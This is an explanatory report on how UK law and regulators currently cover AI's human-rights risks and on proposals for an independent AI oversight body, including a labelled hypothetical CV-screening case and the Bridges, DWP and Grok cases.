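# Proposals for an independent AI oversight body to protect human rights in the UK

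## The law and the regulators that cover AI now

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called on the UK government to introduce an AI Bill and set up a new AI regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In an announcement issued the same day, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said the regulator should be a single, independent statutory body.

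The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) has up to six members from each House of Parliament. It examines how law and policy affect human rights in the UK. It can recommend changes but cannot compel the government to make them. Its AI inquiry began in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions.

The UK has no general statute on AI. Other laws, most of them drafted without AI in mind, apply when someone uses an AI system to do something they already cover. For human rights, the main ones are the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010 and data-protection law. These laws treat the developer of a system (the organisation that designs or trains it) differently from the deployer (the employer, police force or council that uses it), and public bodies differently from private ones. Ravi Naik, a solicitor who specialises in data rights, told the committee at its first hearing,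 *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), that UK legislation contains several inconsistent definitions of AI.

### Whom the Human Rights Act binds

The Human Rights Act lets people enforce the European Convention on Human Rights in UK courts. The Convention protects rights including privacy, fair trials, free expression and freedom of assembly, and forbids discrimination in how people enjoy them. Section 6 of the Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to act, or fail to act, in a way that is incompatible with a Convention right, unless an Act of Parliament left the authority no choice. If a challenge succeeds, the court can quash the decision, as the law reform charity JUSTICE explains in *Public authorities under the Human Rights Act 1998*.

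Police forces, councils, government departments and courts are public authorities in everything they do. Section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 also covers any person or company "certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature", but not for their private acts. A company that runs a prison under contract must respect prisoners' Convention rights, but it owes no such duty to the firm that supplies its office furniture.

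Deciding which functions are public has proved hard. The British Institute of Human Rights, in *Hybrid public bodies*, describes a case about a parish church council in which the court declined to set a single test. The judges considered how far public money pays for the function, and whether the body is using statutory powers, taking the place of central or local government, or providing a public service. They decided that the church council was not a public authority. *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2008) concerned an elderly woman whom the council had placed in a care home owned by a company, Southern Cross. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that the company was not performing a public function under section 6. Parliament later reversed that result for publicly arranged care but left the general approach in place.

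A police force that scans faces in a shopping street therefore has to comply with the Convention. The company that wrote the software almost certainly does not, because making and selling software is ordinary commerce. If a contractor runs a system for a council and in effect takes the council's decisions, a court would have to weigh the factors above to decide whether the contractor must comply.

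The Act does not bind most private developers or deployers. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), confirmed this on 4 February 2026, when the committee questioned three regulators (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). She also gave the usual response, that governments have a duty to protect rights as well as to refrain from violating them, and that successive governments have done so through other legislation, namely equality law against discrimination and data-protection law for privacy. Whether a private company must respect somebody's rights when it uses AI therefore depends on what those other laws require.

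### The Equality Act and the public sector duty

The Equality Act binds public and private employers and service providers throughout Great Britain. It lists nine protected characteristics, including race, sex, disability and age. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of one of them. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. It does not count as discrimination if whoever applies the rule can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Indirect discrimination is probably more important for AI, because a system can produce it without anyone intending it and without any data field marked "race" or "sex".

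Stephenson gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights the example of a November 2025 Home Office report, which found that the facial recognition algorithm used on the police national database produced false matches in up to 9.9% of cases for black women. She traced this to the data. She also pointed out that police in London had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger minority-ethnic populations, a decision that would raise an equality question even if the software were flawless. The Act can apply both to the false matches and to decisions about where the police use the technology.

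Public bodies are also subject to the public sector equality duty. When they exercise their functions, they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Private bodies owe the same duty when they exercise public functions. The duty governs how an authority makes a decision but does not dictate the outcome. For example, before a council commits to buying a fraud-detection system, it must seriously consider how the system may affect groups such as disabled claimants. It may still buy the system, provided the use is otherwise lawful.

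### Automated decisions since February 2026

Data-protection law, mainly the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data. It contains the only rules in general UK law written specifically for automated decisions, which Parliament has recently rewritten.

The old Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with narrow exceptions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive scheme that relies on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026), the law firm Hogan Lovells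 describes these rules and the looser limits on reusing personal data to train AI as the most significant divergence from EU data-protection law since Brexit.

Take an employer whose software scores job applications and rejects the lowest-scoring half. The law firm Wiggin, in *Automated decision making*, sets out the conditions for the rules to apply. The system must be making a decision about a person. The decision must be "significant", meaning that it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. And there must be no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If all of that is true of the employer's software, Article 22C requires the employer to have safeguards that

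- give applicants information about the decisions taken about them,
- let them make representations,
- let them obtain human intervention, and
- let them contest the outcome.

The employer may still leave the decision to the software. As with any processing, the employer needs a lawful basis for using the data, but a decision based on ordinary personal data no longer has to fit one of the old exceptions.

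Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. Under Article 22B, an organisation may not take a significant decision by machine alone if it is based even partly on such data. The exceptions are when the person has given explicit consent, or when a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. The Act places breaches of Articles 22B and 22C in the higher of the UK GDPR's two bands of fines.

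These rules do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision. When they do apply, people can ask for human intervention afterwards as a safeguard. Most of the uncertainty is about involvement before the decision, because the Act does not say how much a person must do for it to be meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data-protection regulator, proposed an answer in draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), the ICO expects somebody to review the case actively before the decision takes effect. Many organisations may not be meeting this expectation without knowing it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment tools only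 supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no one was meaningfully involved.

Article 22D of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that define what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, and to add safeguards. Both Houses must approve the regulations.

The police have their own version of the rules, which covers only decisions with adverse effects. A force may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, as long as it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The rules for the intelligence services are looser still. They cover a decision only if the process gives no one an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision would apparently fall outside them even if someone had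 that opportunity and didn't use it.

The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, which according to Arnold &amp; Porter gives it much more weight than guidance. The code seems not to exist yet, since the *UK Report November 2026* (2026) from Privacy Laws &amp; Business carried an article on what to expect from it.

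### Who enforces what

According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), at least 13 UK regulators have a remit relating to AI. None of them deals only with AI. The EHRC, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom have the broadest role in protecting rights, and the committee questioned these three in February. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers but a board instead of a single commissioner, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

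| Regulator | Main law | AI within its remit | AI outside its remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRC | Equality Act; Human Rights Act | Discrimination by employers, service providers and public bodies; public bodies' respect for Convention rights | Private companies' conduct that affects Convention rights but breaks no equality law |
| Information Commission (formerly ICO) | UK GDPR; Data Protection Act | Any use of personal data, from training a model to running an app | Systems and harms that involve no personal data |
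| Ofcom | Online Safety Act; broadcasting, telecoms and postal law | AI on platforms where users share content, on search services and on pornography sites | The building of models; lawful content that harms only adults |

The EHRC has stronger enforcement powers under the Equality Act than under the Human Rights Act. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that if a system's results look discriminatory, her staff can demand evidence and examine the data behind it. She said that on discrimination, the EHRC lacks capacity more than powers. The EHRC also backs individual claims. It recently supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. In Scotland, the EHRC shares the work with the Scottish Human Rights Commission, which handles devolved human rights matters.

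Of the three, the Information Commission has the most direct oversight of developers. William Malcolm, then an executive director of the ICO, said its remit starts with the training of models. Organisations must assess the risks of their data processing in writing and consult the regulator about certain high-risk uses. The 2025 Act lets the regulator compel witnesses and order a technical report from an outside expert at the company's expense, which Malcolm said would help it check how developers build models and test them for bias. There is some evidence that developers respond to pressure. Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that, according to the regulator, ten developers had changed their data practices by October 2026.

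Malcolm thought these powers were sufficient, but he conceded that the law can be difficult to apply to AI. For example, people have a right to have their data deleted, but developers cannot simply delete it from a trained model and may have to use filters and blocks instead. He also accepted that there were "open questions" about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products.

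Ofcom regulates AI through the online services people use. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, said that staff first ask whether a service is of a type that the Online Safety Act covers, and then whether the content is illegal or harmful to children. Ofcom can impose large fines and can ask a court to order internet providers to block access to a service, though it had not yet tested the blocking power in February. At that time it was investigating X over the chatbot Grok, including whether X had taken proper account of people's privacy. The Act did not clearly cover some chatbots and image generators.

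When the chair asked Breeze what might fall between the three regulators, he could not immediately think of anything. Later in the same session he said that Ofcom has no power over lawful disinformation, which Parliament had deliberately left out of the Act, and that he knew of no UK body that regulates it. Ofcom can act if the disinformation amounts to a crime, such as foreign interference in British democracy. The regulators' accounts of their own powers are useful, but their general assurances need checking against their answers on particular harms.

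None of the three regulators can give or refuse prior approval, which is permission a company must get before it supplies or uses a system. Stephenson and Malcolm said this about their own organisations, and Computer Weekly reports the same of Ofcom. Malcolm said that even when a company has to consult the data-protection regulator about high-risk processing, the regulator has no veto as such.

The remaining regulators each cover a sector or a type of conduct. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, whatever software they use. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software that counts as a medical device. Coverage is uneven. Stephenson described healthcare as well regulated and social security as less so. In evidence published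 by UK Parliament, another witness said education regulators have no explicit remit over the technology schools use.

Four of these bodies, the FCA, the CMA, Ofcom and the data-protection regulator (the ICO), coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in 2020. The forum has no enforcement powers of its own. Its members share knowledge, answer innovators' questions and run joint projects. They also work together in pairs, as Ofcom and the ICO did over Grok. The EHRC is not a member, although it joined a one-off project on fairness in AI.

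### The 2023 white paper

The UK's reliance on existing regulators to oversee AI is partly an accident of history, but it is also government policy. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Regulators were to apply these principles within their own sectors, using their existing powers.

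The principles were not statutory. Ministers said they might later place regulators under a legal duty to have regard to them, but at first wanted to avoid legislation that could hamper innovation or become outdated quickly. The white paper therefore gave regulators no new powers and the public no new rights. A regulator can act on the fairness principle only as far as its own statute allows.

Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the choice of how to regulate AI depends on what it resembles. If it is like electricity, a general-purpose technology, it makes sense to leave it to the regulators of the sectors where its effects are most acute, but if it is more like pharmaceuticals, it may need its own regime. The white paper treated AI like electricity. The former Conservative minister Lord Harper defended it on those lines in a Lords debate in June 2026, reproduced by Parallel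 Parliament (2026). He argued that existing regulators should adopt a number of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation, and that there should be no single AI regulator.

Labour has so far kept the basic structure since taking office in 2024. According to Computer Weekly, the government's position is that the existing framework should regulate AI. Ministers have also pressed regulators to help the technology spread. In January 2026 two cabinet ministers asked the Information Commissioner for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation". The ICO (2026) replied in May with a programme that included the code of practice and guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

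### The AI Security Institute

The government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute, to test the most capable AI models and study their risks. It is part of government and is not a regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in its announcement that developers deal with AISI voluntarily and that it has no statutory power. AISI can therefore examine a model before release only if the developer agrees to provide access. It can tell the developer what it finds, but it cannot stop a release or fine a company for refusing access.

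Regulators still use AISI's expertise. Breeze said that Ofcom works with AISI's team on societal harms and finds this very helpful because Ofcom has no powers over how models are developed.

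## Where existing protection fails

UK law mostly applies to an AI system only once someone uses it. By then the developer has chosen the training data, built the model and sold it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that this leaves responsibility with the users of AI rather than its designers. The committee finds a different problem at each stage of the AI lifecycle, from design and training through release to use and monitoring.

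### Before, during and after use

In October 2025, Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that, outside safety fields such as medicine, very few rules cover developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying AI (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). A company must satisfy medical-device rules before selling diagnostic software, but generally doesn't have to show a regulator anything before selling software that ranks job applicants or flags suspicious benefit claims. Birtwistle added that recruitment and benefits have no regulator of their own.

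People affected by an AI system often do not know it exists. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at JUSTICE, told the committee in December 2025 that people cannot seek redress for harm from AI if they do not know it was used (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). The new rules on automated decisions only partly help. Lefley said they give people no right to know when AI contributes to a decision a person makes. Government departments are supposed to publish records of their algorithmic tools under a transparency standard, but Louise Hooper, a barrister who advises the Council of Europe on AI, said they do not use the standard properly and some tools are missing from the records.

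Someone who does find out then has to work out what went wrong. The fault could lie in the training data, in the vendor's settings or in what the deployer did with the results. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, compared AI with ECG machines, which have suggested diagnoses for as long as he has practised. Doctors learn how those machines work and where they go wrong, so it is fair to hold doctors responsible for interpreting the results. Fong was unsure how to assign responsibility when nobody can explain how an AI system reached its answer.

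Discrimination is especially hard to detect from a single case. Janis Wong of the Law Society told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a system's individual decisions can seem broadly free of bias but form a biased pattern across a whole group.

Organisations often respond that a person makes the final decision. The committee considers that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. This seems right, at least where the reviewer sees only a score, gets no reasons for it and has little time.

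Harm from an AI system can spread quickly. A prejudiced manager affects one office, but Birtwistle said that a bias in a large language model carries through to the products other companies build on it, and that the organisations using those products cannot audit the model. The people affected may then struggle to get redress. Birtwistle cited a legal analysis that his institute commissioned from the agency AWO, which found that the ways of enforcing data and human rights would not work for most people in most cases.

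### How contracts pass the risk to deployers

The Joint Committee on Human Rights says that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. Developers do this mainly through three kinds of contract term. With a disclaimer, the developer makes no promise that the system will be accurate or suitable. A cap limits what the developer will pay if something goes wrong. An indemnity requires the customer to cover the developer's losses if somebody else sues.

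*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) describes terms set by providers of AI coding tools. Replit and Cursor require users to indemnify them. Anthropic's terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over the system's output, but withdraws it if they disabled or ignored the safety features. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues examined the consumer terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as they stood in November 2025. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality and made users responsible for outputs, although users have no control over how the model works.

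An employer or a council would normally buy under a business contract, so consumer terms are only a rough guide. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports figures from TermScout, a company that rates business contracts. In its sample, 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, compared with 81% for online software in general. The gap was larger for legal compliance, where only 17% of AI vendors promised to comply with all applicable laws, compared with 36% for online software. The sample is not specific to the UK, but it suggests that liability caps are common in software contracts and that AI vendors are less willing than other software vendors to promise legal compliance.

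A model developer may exclude liability for what its customers do and leave testing and oversight to them, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the companies that build applications on these models, and the deployers who buy them, a "squeezed middle" that may be unable to pass liability back up the supply chain. In 2024 the government reported early findings that gaps in UK law made it hard to hold developers to account and might expose business users to risks they did not fully understand, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*.

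These contracts settle which company bears the cost. They do not remove a victim's rights, so a person can still sue an employer that discriminated against them. English courts can also refuse to apply an unreasonable exclusion in a company's standard terms, although that protection does not cover many international contracts. Large buyers can negotiate. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, told the committee that a buyer can set requirements and refuse to buy from a developer that does not meet them. A government department might manage this, but a single school probably could not.

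Insurance may not fill the gap either. Hooper said US insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude widespread AI-related liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. If a public body has taken on a developer's risk and cannot insure it, taxpayers will pay for any losses.

### An invented example: screening CVs

Suppose a company in California trains a language model. A UK vendor uses it to build a tool that scores CVs, and a British retailer buys the tool to sift 2,000 applications. The tool never sees a field marked "ethnicity". It has learned from past hiring decisions, however, and gives lower scores to certain schools, postcodes and turns of phrase. These are the results:

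| Applicants | Number | Put forward | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,500 | 450 | 30% |
| Black | 500 | 90 | 18% |

If the rates had been equal at 30%, the tool would have put forward 150 black applicants instead of 90. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and here the ratio is three-fifths. British law has no fixed threshold, so a tribunal would apply the general test for indirect discrimination.

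| Law or body | Before the sale | While the retailer uses the tool | After the rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality Act; EHRC and employment tribunals | Very little, since neither the developer nor the vendor is recruiting these applicants | Forbids the retailer to use the tool unless it can justify the disadvantage | Applicants can sue the retailer; the EHRC can investigate it or support a claim |
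| Data-protection law; Information Commission | Covers the vendor if it handles personal data; covers the developer only if its processing has enough connection with the UK | Requires a written risk assessment, plus safeguards if nobody is meaningfully involved in decisions | The regulator can investigate, impose fines and order the retailer or vendor to stop processing data |
| Human Rights Act | No duty on any of the three companies | No duty on the retailer | No claim against the retailer |
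| Online Safety Act; Ofcom | Does not cover the tool | Does not cover the tool | Does not cover the tool |
| AI Security Institute | Could test the underlying model if the developer agreed | No power over the retailer | No power to order a remedy |

The retailer has the clearest legal duties but probably knows the least about the tool. It can ask the vendor whether anyone has tested the tool for racial bias, but the vendor may not know how the developer trained the model. A vendor also breaks the Equality Act if it knowingly helps an employer to discriminate. But a vendor that has never tested its tool for bias is less likely to know about any, so the law gives vendors little incentive to test.

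The retailer could calculate the selection rates itself if it collects applicants' ethnicity. A smaller employer with 20 black applicants would see about four selected, rather than the six expected under equal treatment, and would have no reason to suspect anything. The vendor could find the pattern by combining results from all its customers, but no law clearly requires it to.

Now suppose a recruiter at the retailer has to approve all 1,460 rejections. At ten seconds each, she will finish in about four hours. If she never changes a result, her involvement is probably not meaningful, and the retailer should offer the safeguards for automated decisions. The retailer may sincerely believe its tool only supports human decisions, which is what many employers told the ICO about their own tools.

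A rejected applicant gets a standard email. If she can prove facts that point to discrimination, the retailer must then prove that it did not discriminate. To do this she needs the selection rates, which she does not have. She can ask for her own data, but that will not show how the tool treated the other 1,999 people.

Suppose she finds the evidence anyway, other applicants join her, and the retailer settles for £60,000. The retailer paid £15,000 for the tool, and its contract caps the vendor's liability at that sum, so the retailer bears at least £45,000 of the cost. Other employers keep using the tool, because the settlement binds only the parties to it. The Information Commission could order the vendor to stop processing applicants' data, which might in effect take the tool off the UK market, but it would first have to establish a breach of data-protection law. The EHRC could investigate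 the retailer and then each of the other employers in turn.

Regulators can sometimes act earlier than this. The ICO audited several suppliers of AI recruitment tools and reported in November 2024 that it had made almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from details such as their names. The audits were useful because the Equality Act barely covers these suppliers, but they examined how the suppliers handled data. A tool can comply with data-protection law in most respects and still select applicants from one group less often than others.

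### Three real cases

**Facial recognition in South Wales.** South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, according to Doyle Clayton's *Court of Appeal* (2020). Cameras at large public events compared people's faces with a watchlist that included suspects and people wanted on warrants. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force and lost in the High Court. He won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, 2020).

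*Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* (Tomlinson, 2020) sets out three ways in which a police force's use of the technology broke the law. The force's interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires, essentially because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force also failed to assess the risks to people's data properly, and it breached the public sector equality duty.

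On the equality duty, the judges found that the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought this might be understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from their duty. So the law required the police to investigate possible bias, but did not require the manufacturer to give them the information they needed.

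Bridges is good evidence that existing law can apply to public bodies' use of AI, but much weaker evidence that people can rely on that law. The ruling came more than three years after the first deployment. Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that Bridges was still the only case on police facial recognition, which she attributed to the cost, time and difficulty of judicial review. She said the 43 territorial forces were writing their own policies on using the technology lawfully. They had no central facility for testing it on police data and often relied on marketing claims about its accuracy.

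**Fraud detection in the benefits system.** The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in claims for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the department's own analysis had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in whom the model selected for investigation. The differences related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for bias by race, sex or religion. The public learned of the analysis because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request. The department responded that an official always makes the final decision.

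In June 2024 the same newspaper had reported on a separate automated system for checking housing benefit. Over three years, about two-thirds of the claims the system flagged as high risk were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people faced unnecessary investigation.

False alarms are not in themselves discrimination, and there may be legitimate reasons for selecting one group more often than another, but claimants are in no position to argue about whether their selection was justified. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that government systems flag people who never learn why, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. The committee also heard that the profiling of prisoners disproportionately affects black and minority ethnic people.

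**Sexualised images made with Grok.** In late 2025, X users got the platform's chatbot, Grok, to produce realistic images that "undressed" real people, including children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these showed people presenting as women.

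Ofcom contacted X in early January 2026 and was not satisfied with the response, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom said in a freedom of information response, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, that it had issued no contravention notices to X or its sister company xAI, which developed Grok. The procedure takes time because Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's response before reaching a final one. The fine can be as high as £18 million or 10% of global revenue, according to The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*.

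Several laws already covered parts of this episode. Sharing intimate images of people without their consent was a crime, whether the images were real or fake. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create such images of adults, but ministers had not yet brought that offence into force and announced only on 12 January that they would. Like other platforms, X had to assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its service, but it did not need permission to release the feature.

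### The argument that existing law is enough

Many lawyers think the law copes better with AI than this account suggests. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that includes senior judges and lawyers, published a legal statement on liability for AI in July 2026. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who advised on the statement, the taskforce concluded that English common law can deal with harm from AI. Where there is no contract, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. An NHS trust cannot escape its duty to patients by blaming a company's software. When the cause is unclear, a court can ask whether a company materially contributed to the damage.

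The government has made a similar argument. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness explaining its approach said that existing laws assign the same responsibilities whether a technology is AI or linear regression, a much older statistical method. The witness mentioned data-protection law, the Human Rights Act and the Equality Act, but accepted that the public sector still had to build its capability to apply them.

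This is strong evidence that existing law already applies to AI. The retailer in the example has to obey the Equality Act whether a person or a machine does the sifting. The police lost in Bridges under laws that do not mention facial recognition. An AI-specific law could also duplicate existing duties and leave people less sure which duty applies.

But the taskforce was answering a narrower question than the committee. Its statement covers private claims for compensation and expressly excludes data protection and public authorities' use of AI, so it does not deal with the main issues in Bridges or the benefits cases. It would not help the rejected job applicant much either, because negligence seldom compensates people for purely financial loss. She would have to rely on the Equality Act.

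The statement also acknowledges gaps. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable when a customer uses it in a way that was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it probably does not cover pure software. The Law Commission plans to review this. The Ada Lovelace Institute was far less confident about AI assistants, and found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms they cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*.

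### Which gaps need a new body

Existing protection can fail because no law applies, because a regulator could enforce the law but does not, or because a law applies but nobody can enforce it.

No general law requires the developer of a high-risk system to show that it is safe before releasing it, or gives a police force the right to inspect the training data behind software it wants to buy. Only Parliament can fill gaps like these, and a new regulator would have nothing to enforce without new legislation. Some of these gaps might not need a regulator. If Parliament extended product liability to software, for instance, injured people could enforce the new law through the courts.

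In other cases the law is adequate and a regulator has the power to act. The Information Commission can already challenge employers whose human review is nominal. The EHRC, though short of capacity, can ask police forces and government departments what they have done to check their systems for bias. Ofcom was able to investigate X as soon as the images appeared. More staff, money and willingness to act would help more in these cases than a new institution, which could easily have the same shortages.

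The argument for a new body is strongest where a duty exists but nobody has enough information to enforce it. In the CV example, the applicant does not know the selection rates, the retailer cannot examine the model, and the vendor has little reason to test it. Neither the EHRC nor the Information Commission has a remit covering discrimination along the whole supply chain. A body with powers over the whole chain could ask the vendor for results from all its customers and find a pattern of discrimination without waiting for an applicant to sue.

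Parliament could get some of the benefit of an independent AI oversight body by giving the EHRC and the Information Commission stronger powers to demand information and requiring them to investigate jointly. This would probably work for discrimination in hiring, where their responsibilities overlap. It would work less well for harms that involve neither discrimination nor personal data, because neither regulator would have a reason to investigate.

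## The bodies that have been proposed

Two parliamentary committees, a Conservative peer and a think tank want Parliament to do more than give existing regulators stronger powers. Representatives of ten organisations have urged the Prime Minister to guarantee an independent oversight body.

The proposals aim to solve different problems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) mainly wants to protect people from AI systems already in everyday use, such as those that sift job applications. The peer and the think tank are more concerned that regulators do not work together well enough. A committee of MPs that scrutinises business and science policy is worried about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which could in the worst case cause a catastrophe.

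### The JCHR's oversight body

The JCHR held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI. In February 2026 one of its Labour members, Baroness Chakrabarti, said the committee had received "a high volume of evidence" that an AI-specific regulator or oversight body would help. The committee agreed its report in September, with ten members present. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 59 findings in the report, including 20 formal recommendations to the government.

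The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends a body that would be the central point of contact for anyone with a concern about AI. It would monitor the harms and risks of AI systems, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish wrongdoing. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the body should also set policy.

The AI Bill would give this body rules to enforce, which the committee wants to be stricter for riskier systems. An app that helps people shop or plan a party would face light requirements, while a system that posed a high risk to human rights would need prior approval. The Bill would ban some uses, such as software that infers people's emotions. According to Rijo, the committee prefers to put broad principles in the Bill and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. Whoever writes those codes would therefore have a lot of influence over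 what developers have to do.

Every company in the supply chain, including the developer, would have duties. *Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation* (So, 2026) quotes the committee's complaint that existing laws "are not directed to the actor that may be best placed" to avert a risk.

In the CV example, the rejected applicant could complain to the new body without first working out whether her problem concerned discrimination or data protection. If other people complained about the same tool, staff could connect the cases. This would still depend on people complaining, which is one reason the committee also wants organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people.

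The Joint Committee on Human Rights says that many regulators deal with some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". A central point of contact implies that the EHRC, the Information Commission and Ofcom would continue alongside the new body. In its announcement, the committee does not answer the difficult question of who should lead when a case belongs to two of these bodies.

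The committee started from human rights, but its plan also covers catastrophic risk. It would prohibit very powerful AI that might cause widespread and very serious harm, including AI that could escape human control. The committee's single regulator is the obvious candidate to decide which models fall under that ban.

### Two proposals for a coordinator

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in 2025. The bill would require the Secretary of State to create an AI Authority through regulations. It is a private member's bill, and few of these become law without the government's support.

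The authority would work across every sector. Holmes, in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, lists its main functions as coordinating regulators, identifying gaps and monitoring systemic risks from AI. Holmes (2025) adds that it would evaluate how well the whole regulatory framework is working and whether regulators are putting the bill's principles into practice. The principles are roughly the five in the 2023 white paper plus inclusion, but Holmes would put them in statute.

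Holmes mainly argues that responsibility is too scattered. In 2024 the government identified 13 regulators that should set out strategic approaches to AI. *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* says that having several regulators without AI expertise can "look like no competent regulator at all". This is unfair to some regulators, such as Ofcom, which Andrew Breeze told the JCHR employs around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The criticism fits recruitment and benefits better, as they have no regulator of their own.

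An authority could identify gaps in oversight, but it would need others to fill them. For example, if its staff reported that nobody checks recruitment software before employers buy it, they could press the EHRC and the Information Commission to do more and tell ministers that the law needs to change. Neither step would get the software tested. The bill's auditing requirements might help, because they would open companies' systems to outside auditors.

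Holmes also cites 2025 research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found 89% public support for an independent regulator. This is good evidence that people want independent regulation of AI, but weaker evidence that they want an authority of this kind, which would leave most enforcement to other bodies.

*An Ethical AI Future*, by the cross-party think tank Policy Connect, proposes a National AI Centre, an independent statutory body with "strong regulatory authority". Like the AI Authority, the centre would bring existing regulators together and look for gaps and overlaps between them. But Policy Connect also wants it to fill the gaps, which suggests that it would do some regulating itself.

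The centre might also lead the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which four regulators now run voluntarily. Policy Connect suggests that Parliament could put the forum on a statutory basis. The centre would ensure that regulators prioritised AI principles in their business plans and had enough resources for the work. It probably could not guarantee resources for a regulator whose budget is controlled by ministers unless it had its own money to distribute.

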